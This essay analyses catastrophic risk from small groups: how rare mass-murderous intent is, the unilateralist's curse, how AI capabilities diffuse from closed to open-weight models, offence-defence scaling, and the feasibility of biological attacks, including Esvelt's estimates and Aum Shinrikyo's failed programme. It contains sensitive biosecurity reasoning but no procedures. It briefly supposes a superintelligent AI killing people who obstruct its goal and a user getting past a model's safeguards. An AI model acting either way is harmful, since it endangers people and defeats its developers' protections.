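Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it themselves. He doesn't estimate how many there are, but he argues that human character varies so much that for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

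This makes it plausible that the residual isn't empty, but gives little indication of its size. One in a thousand and one in a hundred billion are both small fractions, and at the second rate the world most likely contains no such person. The size also depends on the weapon. In the "easy nukes" story, civilisation falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city, and someone might be willing to destroy a city without wanting to end civilisation.

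Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button and asks who might press it. Anyone who did so to cause extinction would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning they wanted everyone else dead. That rules out most violent people. Political terrorists want to change the world and live in it afterwards, and suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive.

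Torres considers five kinds of agent. One is a superintelligent AI system, which might kill people because they were in the way of its goal. Rogue states are unlikely to seek extinction, since they want somebody left to rule. Some radical environmentalists might want to wipe out humanity for the planet's sake, while others, like the American bomber Ted Kaczynski, want only to end industrial society. Religious terrorists are most dangerous when they believe the world must end before God can save it. "Idiosyncratic actors", the last kind, have private grudges, and Torres thinks they may be the largest group. Examples include the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, and Marvin Heemeyer, who wrecked buildings in a Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004 and killed only himself.

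Torres found no notable group whose members wanted to kill both themselves and everyone else. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off an apocalyptic war, but expected its own members to survive. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves and harmed nobody else. Individuals have come closer. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. He believed that it was wrong to bring people into the world and that life should end.

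The typology is useful for sorting motives, but Torres's answers to the button question are guesses. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button. However, they wanted to show other people how powerful they were, and extinction would have left no one to see that power.

A later chapter by Torres, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, instead sorts agents by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, trigger a global war, or cause extinction. This fits the subject better, because someone could cause a global catastrophe without wanting extinction. Devastation as Bostrom defines it can leave up to 85% of people alive, and an attacker could reasonably hope to be one of them.

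### Mass killing, blackmail and mistakes

More people have wanted to kill a great many others than have wanted to kill everyone. Most of those who succeeded ran governments, but small groups have had the same aim. In 1945 about fifty Jewish survivors of the Holocaust, led by Abba Kovner, planned to kill six million Germans in revenge by poisoning the water supplies of several cities. Kovner obtained poison in Palestine, but the British arrested him on the voyage back to Europe and the poison went overboard. The group's members had lived through an extraordinary crime and had no lifelong hatred of humanity, so the number of people willing to commit mass murder may depend on events as well as on people's characters.

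Blackmail could attract a much larger group, because far more people want money or power than want a massacre. A blackmailer would rather not use the weapon. In November 1995 Chechen separatists buried a package of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told a television station where to find it, without setting anything off. As with Gallois's Danish submarine, the victim has to believe that the blackmailer might carry out the threat, but a threat of catastrophe is hard to believe, especially if the blackmailer would die too. Blackmailers might stage a smaller attack to make the threat believable, and even one who never meant to use a real weapon could lose control of it.

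People can also cause a disaster by accident, and Torres thinks many more people could do so than would on purpose. A doomsday sect might release its weapon too early, or a government might launch an attack that goes beyond the limits it expected. Large, well-funded organisations make such mistakes too. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

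Recklessness lies between error and malice. A reckless actor knows the danger and goes ahead anyway, perhaps because a rival might get there first. Checking people for violent beliefs would not catch most reckless or careless users.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning people become dangerous if there are enough of them and each can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each will do so if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm. The most optimistic laboratory then determines whether the discovery is published, even if all the others are against it.

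If publishing would do more harm than good, and each of n laboratories independently has a chance q of misjudging this, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The formula for deliberate attacks has the same form.

| Laboratories | Somebody publishes if q is 1% | Somebody publishes if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

The chance of a misjudgement can be far higher than the chance that someone wants to commit mass murder. Competent scientists often disagree about risk. Rees (2021), in his article with Steven Pinker, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, gives the example of a Canadian team that synthesised the extinct horsepox virus. The work, reported in 2018, implied that somebody could also make smallpox. Some scientists questioned the reasons for the experiment, and others thought the team should not have published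 it even if the experiment was justified.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, for instance by discussing the decision or voting on it. If at least three of the twenty laboratories had to agree before any could publish, a q of 5% would give a total risk of about 8% instead of 64%. Such rules can also block something useful. They don't help against people who mean harm, and they help less if the laboratories all rely on the same mistaken study, because then their errors are not independent.

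### How rare is the intent?

Mass killers are rare, even where weapons are easy to get. The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley counted 172 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2019, or roughly one American in 80 million per year. About 70% of them were suicidal before or during the attack, but most chose a particular school, workplace or other public place as their target.

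Terrorist organisations also kill less than their reputation suggests. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer found that only 39% of 395 organisations active between 1998 and 2005 had killed anybody. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that groups with close ties to local people could lose recruits, money and legitimacy if they killed indiscriminately. About nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of deaths from terrorism, occur in countries already in conflict, where many armed groups are fighting over territory or government. Even among Western jihadists who had gone abroad to fight, at most one in nine came back to join a plot at home.

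This restraint is weaker for an apocalyptic sect that despises its neighbours, and a loner has no supporters to lose. The restraint may also do little to protect people far away, but a weapon that spread as easily as a disease would threaten the group's supporters as well as its enemies.

The number of deaths per terrorist attack follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large attacks are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch showed this in 2007 with data on attacks worldwide since 1968. Among the deadlier attacks, the share that kill at least x people falls roughly as x^−1.4, so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer. Clauset and Ryan Woodard later estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in the four decades to 2007.

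Extending this curve to a global catastrophe gives an almost meaningless answer. An attack that killed 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population, would be about 400,000 times as deadly as the September 11 attacks. If attacks become 25 times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, it would be about 70 million times rarer. If they become only three times rarer, as in the pattern described earlier for chemical and biological attacks, it would be about 470 times rarer. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond any recorded attack. The data also combine what attackers wanted to do with what they were able to do, so they can't show how many would have killed more people with a better weapon.

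### Few willing people or few able ones?

Large attacks may be rare because hardly anybody wants to commit one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, the founder of a research group on long-term risks, who says that most people don't want to do terrorism because "They're busy". He thinks would-be terrorists rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. In the article with Rees, Pinker similarly argues that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. He adds that complex plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, defection or surveillance.

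The competing explanation is that the difficulty of mass killing has hidden how many people want to do it. Someone who would like to kill a million people but sees no way of doing it may never buy materials or tell anyone, and so leaves no trace in the data. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them would eventually act if AI made it easy.

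A simple calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a catastrophic attack if it were easy, and one in 10,000 has the ability. If willingness and ability are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 willing people and, on average, 0.8 who are both willing and able. If a new tool gives one person in 100 the ability, the average rises to 80. But if the people with that ability are a hundred times less inclined to attack than everyone else, the average is again about 0.8.

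Technically able people may not be much less inclined to violence than others. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 45% of the violent Islamists whose university subject they could identify had studied engineering, far more than expected by chance. The FBI concluded that an army microbiologist had posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although a scientific panel later said the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. These cases show that technical training doesn't rule out violence, but neither involved an attempt to kill millions.

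Airline pilots offer a better test, because they already have the means to kill a planeload of people. Investigators have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes since 1982 on a pilot's deliberate act, though officials in some countries dispute the findings. Assuming an average of 200,000 airline pilots over forty years, which is a rough guess, there was one such act for every 1.3 million pilot-years. That rate is about sixty times the yearly rate of mass shootings per American, even though airlines screen their pilots. This somewhat supports the idea that more people act when they already have the means. But many of these pilots probably wanted mainly to die, and killing a hundred passengers is very different from trying to kill a billion strangers.

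Another test is whether more people commit an act when it becomes easier, and fewer when it becomes harder. In England and Wales, suicides fell by about a third between 1963 and 1975, while the gas industry was replacing poisonous coal gas with natural gas. Many people evidently did not switch to another method, so even a modest obstacle can prevent a suicide. Drones made attacks easier for Mexican cartels. According to Kempkey and colleagues, cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels already wanted to kill their enemies, and drones gave them a new way to do it.

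Other cases suggest that intent is rare. Almost any driver could attack a crowd, as a man did with a lorry in Nice in 2016, killing 86 people, but very few have tried. Kempkey and colleagues also note that decades of freely available bomb manuals did not lead to a surge in sophisticated attacks. They attribute this to the difficulty of carrying out an attack. Because a manual removes only one obstacle, the absence of a surge is equally consistent with Amodei's worry.

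Better data on attempts would help decide between the two views. If difficulty is the main obstacle, court files and interrogations should contain many plans that people abandoned because they could not get the materials or make them work. The number of attempts should also rise soon after a method becomes easier. If lack of intent is the main obstacle, abandoned plans should be rare and the number of attempts should stay roughly the same. DNA-synthesis firms and AI companies could add records of the orders and requests they refuse, but they would first have to distinguish would-be killers from researchers, journalists and curious teenagers.

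Kempkey and colleagues separate these questions by treating expected harm as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack. They think skills learned in war zones are unlikely to increase the number of attempts, because training makes people more capable without making them more willing. They consider an increase from AI-assisted planning a "realistic possibility" in the near term (roughly 40–50% on the British intelligence scale they use) and "likely or probable" later (roughly 55–75%). A plotter can ask an AI system follow-up questions without revealing the plan to an accomplice who might report it, although the company running the system may notice. They don't estimate how large the increase would be, and their judgements depend on such groups getting access to capable AI. There is still only limited evidence that AI made any of the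 plots and attacks of 2025 more effective.

### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

Rees and Pinker bet on a version of this disagreement. Rees had predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Bioerror meant an accident with the same effect as an attack, and casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400 that would go to charity, and Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

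Pinker argued that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened before, and that people take pessimists too seriously. Rees replied that rare disasters can outweigh years of steady progress. He especially feared a lone expert who thought the world had too many people and didn't care who became infected.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, but the bet's terms excluded natural pandemics. By April 2020, Ostertag was asking in *All We Have Is Each Other* whether the pandemic was a case of bioerror. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan. Five months later, they wrote that the question might never be settled.

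Even a clear result would have revealed little about the apocalyptic residual, because the bet covered both attacks and accidents. Proof of a laboratory leak would have won Rees the bet without showing that anybody wanted to kill a million people. A clear win for Pinker would not have been strong evidence either, because even if the chance of such an event had been 4% each year from 2003 to 2020, there would have been a 48% chance that none occurred.

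In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley reported in The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* that either Rees or Pinker would pay the $400 at the end of that month. He expected Rees to pay, although he thought Rees had been right. Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, replied that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, even if the bettors later change their minds about the evidence. He said that arguments on both sides had influenced his view of the virus's origin. No public confirmation of the payment has appeared.

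## Do the strong stay ahead as capabilities get cheaper?

The strong usually stay ahead, because whatever makes a capability cheaper for the weak also lets the strong buy more of it. But a lead does not protect anyone by itself. If a capability is dangerous enough, safety depends on having a defence in place by the time the weak acquire that capability, and some attacks are much easier to defend against than others.

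### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes what happens when training an AI model gets cheaper. Better chips lower the price of computation, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

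This lets more actors afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives every actor, including the richest, a higher level for the same money, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a large company, a smaller firm and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". The company becomes able to first, then the firm, and finally the individual. By then the company can do things that nobody could do at the start.

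*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very fast AI progress, estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. If the cost falls at the same rate, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.2 million ($100 million / 3⁴) in four years. $100 million will then buy 81 times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). In the table, 1 is the amount the original capability requires.

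| Year | Price of the original capability | Effective computation for $100 million | Effective computation for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | $11 million | 9 | 0.09 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 81 | 0.81 |
| 6 | $137,000 | 729 | 7.3 |
| 8 | $15,000 | 6,561 | 66 |

The richer actor has a hundred times as much as the poorer one throughout. The poorer one reaches 1 after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years, which is the diffusion lag in this example. Someone with $10,000 would wait about 8.4 years.

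Real costs may fall faster, because the example leaves out cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years. Including this cuts the four-year price to around $310,000 and the poorer actor's wait to 3.2 years. But the leaders keep spending more. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the richer actor's budget doubled every two years, its lead after four years would be 400-fold instead of 100-fold.

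A model with 81 times the computation is not 81 times as capable, let alone 81 times as dangerous. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training computation as GPT-2, which was barely coherent. An 81-fold increase is, in orders of magnitude, about a third of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The lead can also stop mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company with a vast budget can hardly do better than a student. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. It is much the same as the saturation point in the definition of an equalising weapon, and it lets the weak catch up in quality. But a rich actor whose model is no better than anyone else's can still run far more copies of it, so the Colt principle would hold only if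 the extra copies also added little.

### Money, organisation and speed

A lower price helps only those who can use what they buy. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A navy that wants an aircraft carrier has to pay for an expensive ship and also train pilots, deck crews and escorts to work together, which few navies have managed.

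Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to find people willing to die and persuade its other members to accept the method. Horowitz found that older groups with settled ways of operating were less likely to adopt it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA could easily have afforded it but never used it. On this theory, falling costs remove the financial obstacle to adopting a weapon but not the organisational one. The strong don't always find it easier to change how they operate, since a new group has fewer habits to unlearn than an old army.

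In his 2017 essay *The Quick vs. the Strong*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that dissidents, criminals and other outsiders are usually the first to benefit from a new technology because they are more agile. Large institutions adopt it later but have more power for it to magnify. Activists used the early internet to get around censors, and governments later used it for censorship and surveillance. The drone war in Myanmar followed the same course.

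This seems to contradict Pilz and colleagues, who expect the biggest spenders to get new capabilities first, but they are probably describing who develops a technology rather than who uses it. Only a rich company can train a leading AI model, so it has the model before anyone else. Once the model is on sale or free to download, a criminal may well start using it before a hospital or ministry does.

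### How long is the lag for AI?

The example above assumes that everybody trains their own model, but often somebody else has already paid for the training. When a company releases an open-weight model, people who could never afford to train it can download it, and the company can't take it back. If someone stole a closed model's parameters, the effect would be similar. Most people therefore only have to wait until some rich developer publishes an equally good model, which takes much less than four or eight years.

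In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of ability, on which the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly from around three months in October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

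In late 2026, the newest general estimate of the lag behind the leading models on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, was still four months. More recent estimates for particular skills are longer, at about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture and 6–7 months in computer security. The lag is longer still for capable models that can run at home, although in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the leading models within a year.

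The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a lag measured at four months might really be seven or eight. The post warns that some private testers may have used outside hosting services that ran the open models badly, which would exaggerate the difference.

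A lag in months also doesn't measure the leader's current advantage in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured how much earlier a closed model had reached each open model's score on another index. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This performance effect matters a great deal to a business choosing a model. For security, the access effect may matter more, since last year's model could be good enough for an attack.

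None of these figures measures how long it takes a small group to become dangerous. Someone who downloads a model still needs materials, skills and organisation to cause harm with it, so the lag in harmful capability could be much longer than the lag in test scores. It could also be shorter, because companies sell access to closed models, and a customer who gets past the safeguards has no lag.

### Large organisations as defenders

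In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy is more hopeful about what the strong can do with their lead. He argues that new technologies are expensive at first, so large organisations get them before small ones. Most people don't want to hurt others, so those who do will tend to form small groups. Defenders should therefore have a wider range of technologies than attackers.

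His examples include the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines, which came from companies with thousands of employees. Amateurs also tried to make vaccines, but their efforts seem to have relied on sizeable groups of experts, used older methods or worked less well. Defenders can also recruit openly and ask the whole scientific community for help. In 2020, about 4 to 5% of scientific papers were related to Covid-19.

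In Clancy's model, the number of technologies available to large organisations grows at a rate g per year, and small organisations get each one T years later. A share s of the technologies is useful for defence and a share o for attack, and only small organisations attack. The ratio of the defenders' defensive technologies to the attackers' offensive ones is then

(s / o) × (1 + g)^T

If s and o are equal and T is 20 years, the ratio is 1.8 when g is 3% and 3.2 when g is 6%. Faster science therefore improves the ratio, even if it produces more offensive technologies than defensive ones.

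Clancy also considers the possibility that AI gives small organisations a fraction x of the technologies that only large ones would otherwise have. The ratio then becomes

(s / o) / (x + (1 − x) / (1 + g)^T)

With x at one half, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3 when g is 3%, and from 3.2 to 1.5 when g is 6%. Faster science still raises the ratio, but never above 2.

The conclusion depends on the delay T staying the same when science speeds up, which is doubtful if small organisations are mainly waiting for prices to fall. In the cost example, the actor with $1 million is 4.2 years behind when costs fall threefold a year, and would be only 2.1 years behind if they fell ninefold a year. The richer actor would have a hundredfold lead in effective computation in both cases, but defenders would have half as long to use it. Clancy's assumption is more plausible where the delay comes from something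 other than price, such as the years it takes to train a specialist.

Counting technologies is also a crude way to measure safety, because having many defensive technologies doesn't help if none of them works against the attacker's weapon.

Some forecasts fit Clancy's view that science can eventually reduce the dangers it creates. He used a forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic caused by a genetically engineered pathogen. Both groups of forecasters expected the risk to rise and later fall. The estimate fell from 0.41% to 0.13% for experts in the field, and from 0.06% to 0.05% for generalists with good forecasting records. But Clancy says nobody knows how much of the decline the forecasters attributed to better defences.

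### Why a lead is not a defence

A relative advantage is enough to win some contests. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep winning contests of that kind. But a relative advantage does not stop an attack that only has to pass an absolute threshold. If the original capability in the cost table were enough to cause a catastrophe, the actor with $1 million could cause one after 4.2 years, even though the richer actor would have a hundred times what the attack requires.

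The surplus might help indirectly, because a much stronger actor can threaten retaliation, which may deter an attacker who wants to survive and expects to be identified. It would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Against such people, a lead is useful mainly because it gives time to prepare.

That time may be too short. Suppose the lag is four months and defenders need one month to notice a dangerous capability, three to develop a countermeasure and twelve to install it everywhere. They would be exposed for a year after the capability spread. If a new dangerous capability arrived every six months, they would never be fully protected, even though the strong were always four months ahead.

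Each of these steps can go wrong. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not discover everything their models can do before the models are widely available. Defences also take time to install, and better technology doesn't necessarily shorten that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. A key meeting on authorising it in the United States took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

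The actor with the lead often isn't the one that needs defending. An AI company may have the best model, while the likely targets are hospitals or water utilities with old software. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to pay for defensive tools, because the leading developers may not build them on their own initiative. Some tools would also need access to sensitive networks or private messages, and people may reasonably refuse to grant it.

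Defensive work can even help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software flaws, which can be used both to fix the flaws and to exploit them.

### When more spending favours the defender

Falling costs let attackers and defenders both do more, and which side gains more depends partly on how much each was already doing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. They argue that the offence-defence balance changes with the level of investment, whereas earlier writers often expressed it as a fixed ratio, such as $3 of attack to overcome $1 of defence. For example, an invader can go around a wall that covers half a border, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

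In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at a limited number of points along a border. One version has ten points, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice as many troops there as the defender. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. The table shows the formula's results for two armies of the same size.

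| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

As both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can strike more of the thinly held points. Further growth helps the defender, who eventually has enough troops to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever the defender can fully cover every point and full coverage is enough to hold a point.

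They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D) / N usable flaws left. If there are 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 left when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, 9 again when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100.

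AI tools that make flaws easier to find could therefore help attackers for a while and defenders later. The shift towards defenders might come sooner if both sides use similar tools, because they would tend to find the same flaws. But defenders have to invest in the search and find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains the advantage, which is a serious problem for organisations that rarely update their systems.

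### When a single gap is enough

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure how many flaws or soldiers get through, which makes sense if each does limited damage. If a single gap is enough for disaster, growth in defence is much less reassuring, because the defender is safe only once it has closed every gap. In the software example, suppose the defender has found 99 of the 100 flaws. An attacker who has also found 99 has a 99% chance of knowing the one that remains. A weak attacker who finds only one flaw has just a 1% chance, but if 100 such attackers work independently, the chance that at least one finds the last flaw is 63%.

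Missile defence has a similar problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever cover every path a missile might take, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Their example is a warship, but the same calculation applies to cities under nuclear attack. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, one missile in a hundred gets through. The defender should then expect to lose one city to an attack of 100 missiles and ten cities to an attack of 1,000, even with ten times as many interceptors.

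A much richer defender can do better by firing more interceptors at each missile. Four interceptors per missile would let through only one missile in 10,000 if they failed independently, but they would not fail independently if one good decoy could fool all four. Garfinkel and Dafoe say drone swarms might be easier to stop because defending drones can hover around a target and deal with several attackers in turn, but this is far from certain.

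They leave attacks with pathogens to later research. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that biology favours the attacker even if both sides have advanced AI. A remedy has to arrive in time and, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. The attacker can also choose one pathogen from a huge range, while the defender has to be ready for all of them. This would mean that a single gap in the defence is enough for an attack to succeed, so the strong could lose even with a large lead.

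Some defences, such as clean indoor air, work against many pathogens at once, which weakens the argument about range. If defenders could cover the main routes of transmission well enough, biology would be more like the border with ten crossing points. But they would have to install equipment in very many buildings, which they could not do in the few months between the release of a leading AI model and that of its open-weight equivalent.

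## Can small groups now cause a biological catastrophe?

Public evidence suggests that a small group probably cannot cause a biological catastrophe yet, but biology is the field in which a small group is most likely to cause a catastrophe one day. An attacker does not need a large arsenal to spread a disease that passes from person to person, and more people are gaining the relevant laboratory skills. But past attackers killed few people with biological weapons, even when they had plenty of money or expert training. AI models from 2025 helped beginners far more with written problems than with laboratory work, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory test of the stronger models of 2026.

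### Why contagion could equalise attackers

A contagious disease copies itself, unlike a drone or a bomb. Once it is spreading, the number of people it reaches depends mainly on the disease and how people respond, and much less on how many people the attacker first infected.

A simple epidemic model shows how large this effect is. Suppose each infected person infects two others about five days later, and a poor attacker starts with 10 infections while a rich one starts with 1,000. The smaller outbreak takes ln 100 / ln 2, or about 6.6, rounds of infection to reach 1,000 new infections, so the rich attacker is only about 33 days ahead. If nobody is immune or changes their behaviour, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the number of people each early case infects. When R is 2, z is about 80% in both outbreaks, so starting with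 1,000 infections instead of 10 adds almost no harm.

People do change their behaviour, and a delay of 33 days could matter a great deal to defenders. A rich attacker could also pay for research, or release several diseases together as in the multipandemic scenario. The model therefore shows that a small group might not need a state's resources to do enormous harm, but not that it could do as much harm as a state.

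The harm from a deliberate release would depend on the disease. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly one for every 500 people. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is 1.2 billion deaths, which is 80 times higher. A deliberate release could do grave harm across the world and still kill far fewer people than that.

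### Esvelt's case that thousands of people could do it

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that this ability is spreading. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to make a virus in the laboratory by following the most straightforward published instructions. He started with the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that American universities had awarded in the previous 20 years and added at least three times as many scientists from related fields. He then assumed that the United States trains about a third of such people, which gives (2,500 + 7,500) × 3 = 30,000.

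He also expected people with less training to acquire the skills. By his account, other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance within one year and adapt it to other uses within three. Undergraduates can reproduce it after five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13.

Yet Esvelt put the number of people who could start a new pandemic in 2022 at zero, because nobody knew of a virus likely to cause one. He repeated the point in an Asterisk interview, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*. He feared that scientists trying to prevent natural pandemics would identify such a virus and publish their findings. Thousands of people would then suddenly be able to start a pandemic. In the formula for many independent actors, n would stay at zero for years and then jump, instead of doubling steadily. If 30,000 people each had a one in a million chance per year of using that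 ability, the total risk would jump from zero to about 3% a year. At one in 100 million each, it would be about 0.03% a year.

Esvelt thinks that governments have little reason to want such a weapon, since it is slow and kills indiscriminately, although the Soviet biological programme shows that states don't always follow their own interests. He worries more about people he calls "zealots", who want mass death and can't be deterred. He puts their number at more than 1,000, without showing how he got that figure, and says that most of them could not do original research. He doesn't think a catastrophe is inevitable "or even especially likely", but he compares it to a large nuclear war, which governments also try to prevent even though they don't expect one.

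The figure of 30,000 is based on people's qualifications, and nobody has tested how many of them could do the work. Other researchers dispute Esvelt's assumption that detailed written instructions have largely replaced hands-on experience.

The missing knowledge may also be harder to supply than Esvelt expects. Montague agrees with him about what attackers lack, and thinks that finding out how a new organism would behave outside the laboratory is by far the hardest step. They disagree about whether somebody else will provide that knowledge. If scientists published a list of suspected pandemic viruses, some entries would probably be wrong, and an attacker could not easily tell which. But a few correct entries might still be enough for someone willing to try repeatedly.

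### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that had also looked for uranium in Australia, ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a government. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that its followers had donated hundreds of millions of dollars.

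Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row, by a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) report in *オウム真理教* (Aum Shinrikyo, the sect's name) that several leaders had scientific training. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University. The inner circle also included a doctor, a physicist and a chemist with a master's degree.

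In 1990, after its candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election, the sect tried to make botulinum toxin. It produced perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed some from lorries near Japan's parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but had no symptoms of poisoning. The sect turned to anthrax in 1992, and neighbours complained about the smell when it sprayed this from the roof of one of its buildings.

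The simplest explanation is that Aum never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. Bleek thinks the programme would probably have failed anyway, because its production and spraying were also poor. He blames the sect's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better.

Aum was more successful with chemistry. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that a trained chemist could follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria required "a hands-on feel". Endo had trained with viruses, so even an education in a neighbouring field was not enough. Esvelt, by contrast, thinks somebody with Endo's training and money could achieve far more today, because working with viruses has become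 much easier.

Lack of money clearly did not hold Aum back. Danzig and his co-authors found that its leaders did most of the important work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with better skills. The sect's strict hierarchy let it start and fund projects quickly, but the people in charge were often poor judges of the science, and some exaggerated their progress to please the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara. Although the police pursued Aum feebly, it suspended its programmes several times for fear of a raid.

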